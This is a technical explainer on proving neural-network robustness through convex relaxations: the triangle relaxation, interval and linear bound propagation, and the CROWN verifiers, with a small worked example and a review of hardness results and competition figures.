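# Convex relaxation of worst-case adversarial loss in neural network verification

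## The worst-case loss and why it is bounded from above

Convex relaxation is a method for proving that a neural network gives the right answer on every input in some region, without trying the inputs one at a time. Researchers developed it mainly against adversarial examples, which are inputs that differ almost invisibly from an ordinary input but that the network gets wrong. Ruling them out requires knowing how badly the network can do anywhere in the region, and computing that exactly often takes too much computation. Convex relaxation instead solves an easier problem whose answer is always at least as bad as the true worst case. If that answer is still good enough, the network is safe on the whole region.

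Most of the theory concerns classifiers built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Each hidden neuron computes its pre-activation z, a weighted sum of the previous layer's values plus a constant, with the weights and constant fixed, and outputs h = ReLU(z). The last layer has no ReLU and outputs one score per class, called a logit. The network predicts the class with the highest logit.

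The true class's logit on input x is f_y(x), and the logit of a rival class i is f_i(x). The margin over that rival is m_i(x) = f_y(x) − f_i(x), and the prediction is correct if every margin is positive.

A loss turns the logits into a single number that is small when the network does well. The usual choice for classifiers is cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class, where that probability is e^(f_y) divided by the sum of e^(f_j) over all classes j. Dividing top and bottom by e^(f_y) leaves an expression in the margins alone:

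loss = log(1 + Σ e^(−m_i)), summing over the rivals i.

With a single rival this is log(1 + e^(−m)), the logistic loss.

The perturbation set contains the inputs an adversary may choose. Usually it is the ε-ball, all points within distance ε of a given input in some norm. In the most common norm, ℓ∞, every coordinate may move by up to ε independently of the others, so the "ball" is really a box. The worst-case loss is the largest loss on that set:

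worst-case loss = max of L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) formulate robust training as choosing the weights that minimise this maximum, the worst-case loss around each point, averaged over the data. Training is the outer minimisation, while the attacker tries to solve the inner maximisation, which anyone who wants a guarantee also has to deal with.

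### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and two classes. The true class's logit is 1.2 − x2 and the rival's is ReLU(x1 − x2), so the margin is

m(x) = 1.2 − x2 − ReLU(x1 − x2).

The original input is (0.5, 0.5) and ε is 0.5, so the perturbation set is the unit square [0, 1]². The only ReLU has pre-activation z = x1 − x2, which ranges from −1 to 1, so the adversary can switch it on or off.

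At the centre, the margin is 0.7 and the loss is log(1 + e^(−0.7)), about 0.403. Because x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) equals the larger of x1 and x2, the margin is 1.2 − max(x1, x2). Its minimum is 0.2, reached wherever either input equals 1. The worst-case loss is therefore log(1 + e^(−0.2)), about 0.598, and no point in the square changes the prediction. A general method must work from the weights alone, so a fair test of it is how close it comes to the minimum margin of 0.2.

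### Why the maximum is hard to compute

Maximising the loss here means minimising the margin. Minimisation is easy when a function is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight chord between any two of its points. Any local minimum of a convex function, a point that is lowest in its own neighbourhood, is also lowest everywhere. The example's margin is not convex. Along the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), it starts at 0.2, rises to 0.7 at the centre and falls back to 0.2. Every downhill path in this small network still ends at 0.2, but larger networks can have many local minima, and a search can stop at one that is not the lowest.

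The ReLUs make exact verification hard. Wurm (2024) shows in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* that if every neuron only outputs its weighted sum, checking robustness over an ℓ∞ ball takes polynomial time, because the problem reduces to linear programs. A linear program minimises a linear function subject to linear equalities and inequalities, and can be solved efficiently.

A ReLU is linear except at one kink, so the problem becomes linear once each neuron is fixed as either on, with z ≥ 0 and h = z, or off, with z ≤ 0 and h = 0. In the example, this gives two linear programs, one for x1 ≥ x2 and one for x1 ≤ x2, and both have a minimum of 0.2. But Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex* that n ReLUs can produce 2^n cases. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks they verified had 300 ReLUs each, and 2^300 exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe.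 Their solver could handle these networks because it did not have to split most of the ReLUs.

Katz and colleagues proved that finding a violating input is NP-complete, so no algorithm can do it quickly in every case unless P = NP. A proposed input is quick to check, but a fast way of finding one would also give a fast way of solving thousands of other problems for which no fast algorithm is known. Their proof encodes 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for a set of variables so that every clause in a list has at least one true entry out of three. If the entries q1, q2 and q3 are each 0 or 1, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3) is 1 when the clause holds and 0 when it fails. The sum of these expressions over n clauses can reach n only if some assignment satisfies the formula.

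Inputs strictly between 0 and 1 complicate this argument, since three entries of 1/3 would also satisfy a clause. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, avoids this problem with a construction that uses one hidden layer and four ReLUs per clause. Rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers that network's output, so no fractional input can produce a higher output than the best 0/1 input.

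Restricting the network's shape does not make the problem much easier either. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that it is still hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows the same for deep networks only four neurons wide with one input between 0 and 1.

Even approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, as Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. They also show that brute-force listing of every linear piece of the network is essentially the best possible method in general, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time.

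These hardness results all concern worst-case networks. Soltanalian shows that the hardness persists when the weights are slightly perturbed. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 2^(−11) on every weight, no exact verifier can be fast on average for every starting network, under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. Soltanalian notes that the theorem leaves open whether typical trained networks are hard to verify. The approximation results imply that a relaxation that always runs quickly must be loose on some networks.

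### Attacks bound the loss from below, relaxations from above

Attacking the network is a way to study the worst case with little computation. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves each coordinate by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind and projects the point back into the ball whenever it leaves. Both attacks return an actual input in the ball, so the worst-case loss is at least the loss at that input. In the example, an attack that stopped early at (0.5, 0.9) would find a margin of 0.3 and a loss of about 0.554. This is a correct lower bound on the worst-case loss of 0.598, but it doesn't limit how much higher the worst-case loss could be.

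Mądry and colleagues argued that projected gradient descent (PGD) comes close to finding the worst-case loss in practice. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found many local maxima, but their loss values were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conceded that an isolated, much higher maximum could still exist.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built such cases deliberately in *SoundnessBench*. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen points while resisting attack everywhere else. A total of 206 planted errors survived both PGD, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and AutoAttack, a standard bundle of several attacks. In the two networks where they measured the distance, the hidden points were on average less than 0.001 from correctly classified inputs, inside balls of radius 0.5 and 0.2. Because the networks were trained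 to contain these errors, the experiment doesn't show how common such errors are in ordinary networks, but it does show that a failed attack, however long, doesn't prove robustness.

A relaxation bounds the worst-case loss from above by enlarging the set of allowed values until it is convex. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. The pairs (z, h) with h = ReLU(z) form a bent line, which is not convex because (−1, 0) and (1, 1) lie on it but their midpoint (0, 0.5) does not. The best-known relaxation, the triangle relaxation, adds the missing points for one ReLU at a time. Minimising the margin over the enlarged set is then tractable, often as a linear program.

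Since the enlarged set contains every genuine input, the relaxed minimum cannot be higher than the true one. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) base their whole comparison of methods in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* on this inequality. The difference between the two values is the relaxation gap. Any gap comes from the extra points in the enlarged set, which correspond to no real input.

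Suppose a relaxation of the example gives a lower bound of 0.1 on the margin. This bound is loose, since the true minimum is 0.2. Because it is positive and holds at every point of the square, it still certifies that the prediction cannot change there. A lower bound of −0.1 would also be valid, but it would not certify the prediction, because the negative value might come from one of the extra points the relaxation adds.

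Attacks give a lower bound on the worst-case error, and relaxations give an upper bound. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2018) trained a classifier of handwritten digits to have a low relaxed bound. PGD with ε = 0.1 raised its error rate to 4.11%, and the relaxation gave an upper bound of 5.82% for any attack of that size. For the same architecture with ordinary training, PGD raised the error rate to 81.68%, and the relaxation gave only the trivial bound of 100%.

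### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it decides every query correctly. A relaxation on its own is sound but incomplete, because a negative bound does not show whether the property holds. Exact search, which splits the problem into cases where ReLUs are on or off, can be complete, but it takes longer to run.

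Verification still takes a lot of computation in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a test of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won that year's contest, on six image classifiers. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, it ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 queries, or about 5%, even though the networks' training was meant to make certification easy.

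The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and none for "unknown", and deducts 150 for a wrong one, so one false claim cancels fifteen correct answers. Verifiers do make false claims, because the code can have bugs even when the method is sound. Zhou and colleagues used planted errors to expose false certificates from three established verifiers. Two of these verifiers shared a software library that silently mishandled one kind of pooling layer. In the 2026 contest, 8 of the 13 tools had at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a required counterexample, though the winner had only one.

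### From the loss to the margins

A certificate concerns margins, and the worst-case loss combines all of them into a single number. Wong and Kolter connect the two in a short argument.

Cross-entropy depends only on differences between logits, so subtracting the true class's logit from every logit leaves the loss unchanged. The true class's logit becomes 0 and each rival's becomes −m_i, where m_i is the true class's margin over rival i. The loss rises whenever any margin falls, so replacing each margin with its own minimum over the perturbation set cannot lower the loss.

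Minimizing each margin separately can loosen the bound even before any relaxation, because different rival classes may come closest at different inputs. Suppose a three-class network has margins of 0.2 and 1.0 at one input and 1.0 and 0.2 at another, and that its loss peaks at these two inputs. The true worst-case loss is log(1 + e^(−0.2) + e^(−1)), about 0.782. Substituting both minima gives log(1 + 2e^(−0.2)), about 0.970, which no single input attains.

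The exact minima are as hard to compute as ever, so the last step replaces each of them with a lower bound b_i from a relaxation. That raises the result again, or leaves it alone:

worst-case loss ≤ log(1 + Σ e^(−b_i)).

This inequality is the cross-entropy case of Wong and Kolter's Theorem 2, which covers any loss that stays the same when a constant is added to every logit and grows as margins shrink. They used the right-hand side as a training objective, but the inequality holds for any ReLU network, regardless of how its weights were set.

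If every b_i is positive, the prediction cannot change anywhere in the ball. A loss bound below log 2, about 0.693, also guarantees this, because the sum of the e^(−b_i) is then below 1 and so every b_i must be positive. The running example has only one rival, so taking the minima separately does not loosen the bound, and a margin bound of 0.1 gives a loss bound of about 0.644, compared with the true value of 0.598.

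The remaining step is to find good values of b_i. A margin is a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs, and each layer's weighted sums are linear too, so only the ReLU constraints prevent this minimisation from being a linear program.

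## Replacing each ReLU with a convex region

The triangle relaxation turns the minimisation into a linear program by replacing each equation h = ReLU(z) with three linear inequalities.

### Deriving the triangle

Suppose z always lies between l and u, where l < 0 < u. Over this interval, the graph of the ReLU has two straight pieces, a flat one from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and a sloping one from (0, 0) to (u, u). Any convex region that contains the graph must contain these three endpoints, and therefore the whole triangle between them. The triangle is convex and contains both pieces, so it is the smallest such region.

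Two of its sides run along the ReLU and give h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. The third is the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u), which rises by u over a horizontal distance of u − l:

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Salman and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For any bounded activation function, the smallest closed convex region containing its graph lies between the greatest convex function below the graph and the smallest concave function above it. The ReLU is convex, so the lower boundary is the ReLU itself and the upper boundary is the chord.

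A stable neuron needs no relaxation. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on and its graph is the segment h = z. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and h = 0. A verifier has to write these cases as equalities because the chord formula fails when zero lies outside the interval. For example, with l = 1 and u = 2, the formula would require h ≤ 0 at z = 1, where the true output is 1.

For an unstable neuron, all the error lies above the graph. At a given z, the relaxation lets h take any value from ReLU(z) up to the chord. To the left of zero the distance between the two is u(z − l)/(u − l), which grows with z. To the right it is u(z − l)/(u − l) − z, which simplifies to −l(u − z)/(u − l) and shrinks with z. The largest error is therefore at z = 0:

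largest error = −ul/(u − l).

The error is 0.5 when l = −1 and u = 1, but only about 0.09 when l = −1 and u = 0.1. It is always smaller than both u and −l, so a neuron whose input can go only slightly above zero, or only slightly below it, adds little error.

Since h can exceed ReLU(z) but never fall below it, the error matters only where a higher h reduces the margin. If a network has one hidden layer and every unstable neuron has a positive weight in the margin, minimising the margin brings each h down to ReLU(z), and the relaxed minimum is exact. In the running example, the weight is −1, so a higher h does reduce the margin.

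### From a solver's subroutine to a certificate

Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, brought these inequalities into neural network verification. In his exact solver, Planet, a logical search component chose which neurons were on or off, and a linear program checked whether each partial choice was possible. Because the linear program used a triangle for every undecided neuron, it could rule out many combinations at once, before the search had fixed most of the neurons.

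Ehlers tested the idea on 500 queries about a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. The general-purpose solvers Gurobi and Yices were impractically slow with an exact encoding alone. Both became much faster with his linear constraints added, and Gurobi then outperformed Planet in most cases. This suggests that the relaxation mattered more than Planet's specialised search.

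Wong and Kolter used the relaxation without the search. Their "adversarial polytope" is the set of all logit vectors that inputs in the ε-ball can produce, and despite its name it is generally not convex. Replacing every ReLU with its triangle gives a larger, convex set called the convex outer adversarial polytope.

### The linear program for a whole network

The program's variables are the input x and the values z and h of every hidden neuron. To bound the margin over rival i, it minimises f_y − f_i subject to these constraints:

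- Each input coordinate stays within ε of its original value.
- Each pre-activation equals its weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, plus its constant.
- h = z for every neuron with l ≥ 0, and h = 0 for every neuron with u ≤ 0.
- h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and (u − l)h ≤ u(z − l) for every unstable neuron.

The weighted sums remain exact equalities, so the only approximation comes from the triangles, one per unstable neuron. If no neuron is unstable, the program gives the true minimum. A classifier with K classes needs K − 1 such programs, one for each rival class.

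The same triangles appear when one loosens a standard exact formulation, known as big-M. Lastruccio, Schulte and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks*, describe it as the most common way to embed a trained ReLU network in an engineering optimisation problem. It gives each neuron a switch δ, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off, and requires

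h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ uδ and h ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

Setting δ = 0 forces h = 0, and setting δ = 1 forces h = z. The exact problem is hard because a solver has to search over all the combinations of zeros and ones. If δ may instead take any value between 0 and 1, so that a neuron can be partly on, the first upper limit on h rises with δ and the second falls. The largest possible h is therefore where the two limits meet, at δ = (z − l)/(u − l). Both limits there equal u(z − l)/(u − l), which is the chord, so relaxing δ in the exact problem gives the triangle relaxation.

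### The triangle bound on the running example

The example's only ReLU has z = x1 − x2, which ranges from −1 to 1, so its triangle is h ≥ 0, h ≥ x1 − x2 and h ≤ 0.5(x1 − x2) + 0.5. The program minimises 1.2 − x2 − h. Because h has a minus sign, the minimum lies on the chord, and substituting the chord for h gives

1.2 − x2 − 0.5(x1 − x2) − 0.5 = 0.7 − 0.5(x1 + x2).

This is lowest at (1, 1), where it equals −0.3, so the worst-case loss is at most log(1 + e^0.3), or about 0.854. The true value is about 0.598. The true minimum margin is 0.2, so the prediction is robust on the whole square, but the triangle relaxation does not certify it.

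At the relaxed minimum, x1 = x2 = 1, z = 0 and h = 0.5. No input produces this combination, because a ReLU with a pre-activation of 0 outputs 0. The actual margin at (1, 1) is 0.2. The relaxation gap is 0.5, the triangle's largest possible error, because the minimum falls at z = 0.

The point (0, 0.5) lies midway between two states the neuron can reach, (−1, 0) and (1, 1). Those states come from the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), whose midpoint is (0.5, 0.5). With h = 0.5 at that midpoint, the margin would still be a harmless 0.2. But the triangle relates h only to z, and z is also 0 at the input (1, 1), so the relaxation allows h = 0.5 there too. Salman and colleagues stress that the triangle is optimal only for a single activation, and that the full set of values a network can produce may have a tighter convex relaxation.

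A smaller perturbation set gives a smaller triangle. In a ball of radius ε around (0.5, 0.5), z lies between −2ε and 2ε. The same calculation gives a relaxed minimum of 0.7 − 2ε, while the true minimum is 0.7 − ε. The relaxation certifies any radius below 0.35, half the true limit of 0.7.

Wong and Kolter saw the same tendency when they plotted the outer polytope for random networks with two inputs, four hidden layers of 100 neurons and two outputs. The polytope matched the true set very closely for small ε but became much looser as ε grew to 0.25. A larger ε makes more neurons unstable and enlarges each unstable neuron's triangle. They cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from networks with random weights.

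### Where the pre-activation bounds come from

The chord that forms the triangle's upper side depends on l and u, so writing the program requires bounds for every hidden neuron. As l decreases and u increases without limit, the chord's height at z = 0 also grows without limit, and the relaxed margin can become arbitrarily low.

Bounds that are valid but too wide also weaken the result. If we knew only that z lay between −2 and 2 in the example, the chord would be 0.5z + 1, and the margin bound would drop from −0.3 to −0.8. Wong and Kolter write that loose bounds give the adversary too much "freedom" to create activations in later layers that correspond to no actual input. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on the verifier that won the 2026 competition, likewise starts its derivation with pre-activation bounds already in place.

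The bounds for the first hidden layer are exact and need no solver. Over a box of radius ε, a weighted sum ranges over its value at the centre plus or minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. In the example, the value at the centre is 0, ε is 0.5, and the weights are 1 and −1, so z ranges from −1 to 1.

The bounds for the second layer come from the linear program described above, with the network cut off after that layer's weighted sums. The program minimises and then maximises one neuron's z instead of a margin. It contains only the first layer's triangles, whose bounds are already available. The minimum and maximum are the neuron's l and u, which determine its triangle. Repeating this for each neuron, layer by layer, gives all the hidden-neuron bounds that the margin programs need.

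These bounds are always valid, but from the second layer on they may not be exact, and any looseness widens the triangles in later layers. Roth (2021), in *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification*, notes that finding exact pre-activation bounds is as hard as solving the exact certification problem.

Ehlers's tool, Planet, instead starts with rough bounds for the whole network from interval arithmetic, which passes a range for each neuron from layer to layer. It then minimises and maximises every neuron's value by linear programming, rebuilds the triangles with the new bounds and repeats. It also adds the violation it is searching for as a constraint, for example that the rival class scores higher than the correct one. The resulting bounds hold only for inputs that violate the property, but those are the only ones that matter to the search. If the constraints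 become impossible to satisfy, no such input exists.

This settles the running example. A violation means a margin of 0 or less, so h ≥ 1.2 − x2. Together with the chord 0.5z + 0.5, this requires x1 + x2 ≥ 1.4, so z must lie between −0.6 and 0.6. The new chord, 0.5z + 0.3, requires x1 + x2 ≥ 1.8, so z must lie between −0.2 and 0.2. The next chord, 0.5z + 0.1, requires x1 + x2 ≥ 2.2, which is impossible in the unit square. Therefore no input violates the property, although a single pass with the triangle could not prove it.

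Larger networks can still defeat the method, even with Planet's search on top. On a digit classifier with 1,341 nodes, Planet took 1 minute 47 seconds to prove that changing the pixels of one image of a 3 by up to 8% could not make the network read it as a 4. When Ehlers allowed changes of 12%, it ran out of time after four hours. (In both tests the pixels near the image's edge stayed fixed.)

Wong and Kolter leave the violation out of their programs, as do Salman and colleagues, so their bounds hold for every input in the perturbation set. The example's bound remains −0.3 under this standard version of the relaxation.

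### What the programs cost

Each hidden neuron after the first layer requires two linear programs, and each rival class requires one. A network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and ten classes therefore requires 200 + 9 = 209 programs per image. The number of programs grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, but the programs also get larger with depth, because the program for a neuron includes all the layers before it. Salman and colleagues found that the average solving time rose from layer to layer.

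They solved all of these programs to find out how tight the triangle relaxation could be at its best. By their estimate, a network with 10,000 neurons needs roughly 10,000 programs per image, counting only one per neuron. At ten seconds each, ten images would take about 11 days if the programs ran one after another. The whole study took around 100 million programs and more than 22 years of processor time. It was feasible because neurons in the same layer do not depend on one another, so a cluster of 1,000 machines could solve their programs in parallel.

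Graphics processors may make bound tightening faster. The linear programs for tightening bounds share the same constraints and differ only in what they minimise or maximise. In *Batched First-Order Methods for Parallel LP Solving in MIP*, Blin, Gualandi and colleagues (2026) therefore solve many of them together, turning repeated matrix-vector products into one matrix-matrix product. On one benchmark problem, these products took the same time for 512 programs as for 32. The method is designed for optimisation problems in general, but neurons in one layer of a network fit the same pattern. A verifier would still have to process the layers in order and convert the solver's approximate answers into guaranteed bounds.

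Pruning a network can also make it easier to bound. Lastruccio and colleagues prove that setting some weights to zero, with the others unchanged, never widens the bounds from interval arithmetic. In tests on more than 1,000 networks, removing weights or neurons made exact optimisation between ten and ten thousand times faster, partly because the bounds were tighter and partly because the pruned problems were smaller and had fewer switches to search over.

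For large networks, a common compromise is to solve only the final margin programs exactly and to use approximations that take less computation for l and u. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) still lists linear programming as one way to tighten bounds, along with a lighter method that substitutes linear bounds backwards through the network. The lighter method needs a single lower line for each neuron, whereas the triangle has two. For example, *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) keeps the chord as the upper bound and uses h ≥ αz as the lower bound, for some α between 0 and 1. This region is larger than the triangle, but bounding a network with it doesn't require a linear programming solver.

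## Computing bounds by passing intervals and lines through the network

Solving linear programs neuron by neuron takes too long for large networks, so most verifiers compute their bounds with matrix multiplications instead. The simplest method passes an interval for each neuron forward through the network. Another method gives tighter bounds by working backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with a straight line until only a linear function of the input remains.

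### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) calculates a range for each neuron using only the ranges in the previous layer. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) set out the usual version in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They describe each interval by its centre μ, which is the midpoint, and its radius r, which is half the width. For a layer with weight matrix W and constants b,

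new μ = Wμ + b and new r = |W|r,

where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. The weights lose their signs in the second formula because each incoming value can lie on either side of its centre. A weight of −3 therefore widens the interval exactly as much as a weight of 3.

The ReLU step is simpler because ReLU(z) never decreases as z increases. If z lies between l and u, then ReLU(z) lies between ReLU(l) and ReLU(u).

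In the running example, z lies between −1 and 1, so h lies between 0 and 1. Like x2, h has centre 0.5 and radius 0.5, so the margin 1.2 − x2 − h has centre 1.2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.2 and radius 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Its lower bound is −0.8, which gives a loss bound of log(1 + e^0.8), or about 1.171. The triangle relaxation gave a margin bound of −0.3 and a loss bound of 0.854, and the true worst-case values are 0.2 and 0.598.

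A margin of −0.8 would require x2 = 1 and h = 1 at the same time, but h reaches 1 only at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. Each interval is correct, and the error comes from treating x2 and h as independent.

Interval bounds can be loose even without any ReLU. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example. Let x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, and let one layer compute y1 = x1 + x2 and y2 = x1 − x2, which both lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds them, interval arithmetic gives a range from −4 to 4. But y1 + y2 equals 2x1, which stays between −2 and 2, so the interval is twice as wide as it should be.

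Gowal and colleagues remove one instance of this error at the output. Suppose the true class's logit is 2h + 0.5 and the rival's is h, with h between 0 and 1. Bounding the two logits separately gives a worst margin of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Subtracting them first gives h + 0.5, which is at least 0.5. Because the last layer has no ReLU, a verifier can subtract the rival's weights from the true class's weights before computing any interval, and the resulting bound is never looser than the one from separate intervals. Subtracting first makes no difference in the running example, because the two logits share no hidden neuron.

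The method is attractive because it is fast. Using the centre and radius of each interval takes two matrix multiplications per layer. Using the endpoints would take four, because positive and negative weights need opposite ends of each interval. Gowal and colleagues say the whole calculation takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. They acknowledge that the bounds can be quite weak for networks in general, and they get useful bounds by including the intervals in the training loss.

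### Linear bound propagation

Interval propagation loses the dependencies between values because it immediately reduces each neuron to two numbers, a lower and an upper bound. Linear bound propagation keeps linear formulas and substitutes numbers only at the end. In the example with y1 and y2, substituting the formulas gives (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2x1, which removes the spurious width.

The ReLUs are the only obstacle to substituting all the way back to the input. Each unstable ReLU therefore gets two lines, one that is never below it on [l, u] and one that is never above it. To find a lower bound on a margin:

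1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs plus a constant.
2. Replace each output h with a line in its pre-activation z. If h has a positive coefficient, use the lower line. If the coefficient is negative, use the upper line, because a larger h reduces the margin. For a stable neuron, use h = z or h = 0, which is exact.
3. Replace each z with its weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and collect the terms.
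4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the inputs are left. The margin is now at least a·x + d for some list of coefficients a and some constant d.
5. Minimise a·x + d over the perturbation set.

No step needs a solver. In steps 2 and 3, a row of coefficients is multiplied first by the slopes of the chosen lines and then by the layer's weight matrix, while the constants accumulate separately. Step 5 has a closed formula. Over a ball of radius ε around x0 in the ℓp norm, the minimum is

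a·x0 + d − ε‖a‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm ‖a‖q is the dual norm of ℓp. For an ℓ∞ ball, q is 1 and the norm is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, because the adversary can move every coordinate by the full ε in the harmful direction. For a Euclidean ball, p and q are both 2.

In the running example, h has coefficient −1 in the margin, so the rule gives the upper line, the chord. Substituting it produces 0.7 − 0.5x1 − 0.5x2, the same linear function as in the triangle relaxation. The function equals 0.2 at the centre (0.5, 0.5). The coefficients' absolute values sum to 1, so the last step subtracts 0.5 × 1, and the bound is −0.3.

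The same pass works for other norms. If the adversary can move the input only within a disc of radius 0.5 around the centre, z lies between about −0.707 and 0.707, and the chord is 0.5z + 0.354. The linear bound is then 0.846 − 0.5x1 − 0.5x2, which is 0.346 at the centre. The Euclidean length of the coefficients is 0.707, so the last step subtracts 0.5 × 0.707 ≈ 0.354, which gives a bound of about −0.007. Because this is slightly below zero, it does not certify the prediction, even though the true minimum on the disc is still 0.2.

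On the square, the backward pass gives exactly the same answer as the linear program, because the minimum depends only on the chord, which both use. In general the pass can be looser, because it uses a single lower line for each neuron, while the linear program can use both lower sides of the triangle at once. Salman and colleagues describe the pass as a greedy way to solve the relaxed problem.

The chords require pre-activation bounds, which the same algorithm can compute. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replace the two linear programs per neuron with backward passes that start from that neuron's z instead of from a margin. As *BaB-prob* (2025) notes, interval arithmetic is a faster way to compute these bounds but usually gives wider ones.

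### Choosing the lower line

The chord is the best upper line, since any other line that stays above the ReLU on [l, u] is at least as high throughout that interval. There is no single best lower line. The bound h ≥ αz is valid for any slope α between 0 and 1, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

Fast-Lin, the method of Weng and colleagues, uses the slope of the chord, α = u/(u − l). Salman and colleagues note that DeepZ, another 2018 verifier, makes the same choice. The neuron's output then lies in a strip between two parallel lines, so

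h = αz + e, with e between 0 and −ul/(u − l).

The height of the strip is the triangle's largest error, which the triangle allows only at z = 0 but the strip allows at every z. Each unstable neuron adds one independent error term e. The set of values a layer can take under these rules is a zonotope, the shape formed by adding line segments together.

Parallel lines also reduce computation. The slope is the same whether the coefficient of h is positive or negative, so the lower and upper bounds share one set of coefficients and differ only in their constants. Weng and colleagues say they chose parallel lines for efficiency. Wong and Kolter derived the same layer-by-layer procedure from the dual of the linear program.

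*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced CROWN, which drops the requirement that the lines be parallel and includes Fast-Lin as a special case. It also covers tanh, sigmoid and arctan activations. For ReLUs, CROWN and the 2019 verifier DeepPoly use a lower slope of 0 or 1, whichever leaves less area between the lower line and the chord. With slope α, that area is

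½(u − l)[(1 − α)u − αl].

This expression is linear in α, so it is smallest at slope α = 0 if u < −l and at slope α = 1 if u > −l. For l = −1 and u = 0.1, slope 0 leaves an area of 0.055, while Fast-Lin's parallel line leaves 0.1.

A small area doesn't guarantee a good bound, because the area doesn't depend on how the rest of the network uses the neuron. The table below gives the lower bound that each slope produces for functions of a single input x between −1 and 1, with z = x. Each function has a true minimum of 0.

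| Function | Slope 0 | Slope 0.5 | Slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| ReLU(x) − 0.5x | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| ReLU(x) − x | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |

In the second row, replacing the ReLU with αx leaves (α − 0.5)x, whose minimum on the interval is −|α − 0.5|. Slopes 0 and 1 both give −0.5, while slope 0.5 cancels the other term and gives the exact answer, 0. The neuron has the same l and u in all three rows, but each row needs a different slope, so no rule based on l and u alone could get all three right.

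Since u = −l here, every slope leaves the same area, and Fast-Lin's slope is 0.5. Fast-Lin therefore beats CROWN on the second function, although Salman and colleagues say that CROWN and DeepPoly can achieve better verification results overall.

The first row shows that linear bounds can be looser than intervals. With slope 0.5, the lower bound on ReLU(x) is −0.5, although a ReLU's output is never negative and interval arithmetic gives 0. Both bounds are valid, so a verifier can compute both and keep the tighter one.

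The order can also reverse in practice. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) bounds individual attention layers of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. CROWN outperformed intervals on small models but did worse on GPT-2. The cause may differ from the one in the table, because attention multiplies variable quantities together.

### Tuning the slopes

α-CROWN, introduced in 2021, makes each lower slope a variable and searches for values that raise the bound. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe it layer by layer in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*. The verifier first uses the bounds it already has for earlier layers to compute l and u for the current layer's neurons. It then replaces the ReLUs with lines whose lower slopes can be anything from 0 to 1, substitutes back to the input, and maximises the resulting bound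 over the slopes.

The maximisation uses gradient ascent. The backward pass uses only ordinary arithmetic on the slopes, so the software that differentiates a loss during training can also differentiate the bound with respect to each slope. For ReLU(x) − 0.5x, the bound is −|α − 0.5|. Starting from α = 0, each increase in α raises the bound by the same amount until α reaches 0.5, so five steps of 0.1 raise the bound from −0.5 to 0.

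Gradient ascent may not find the best slopes in a large network, but the certificate is still correct because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line. The verifier can therefore stop after any step and keep the best bound so far.

The slopes also affect the pre-activation bounds, because these come from their own backward passes. Better slopes in an early layer can narrow the interval between l and u in a later one, which lowers the later layer's chords. In its tool description for Ladner and colleagues, the α,β-CROWN team says that the tool jointly optimises the bounds of the intermediate and final layers.

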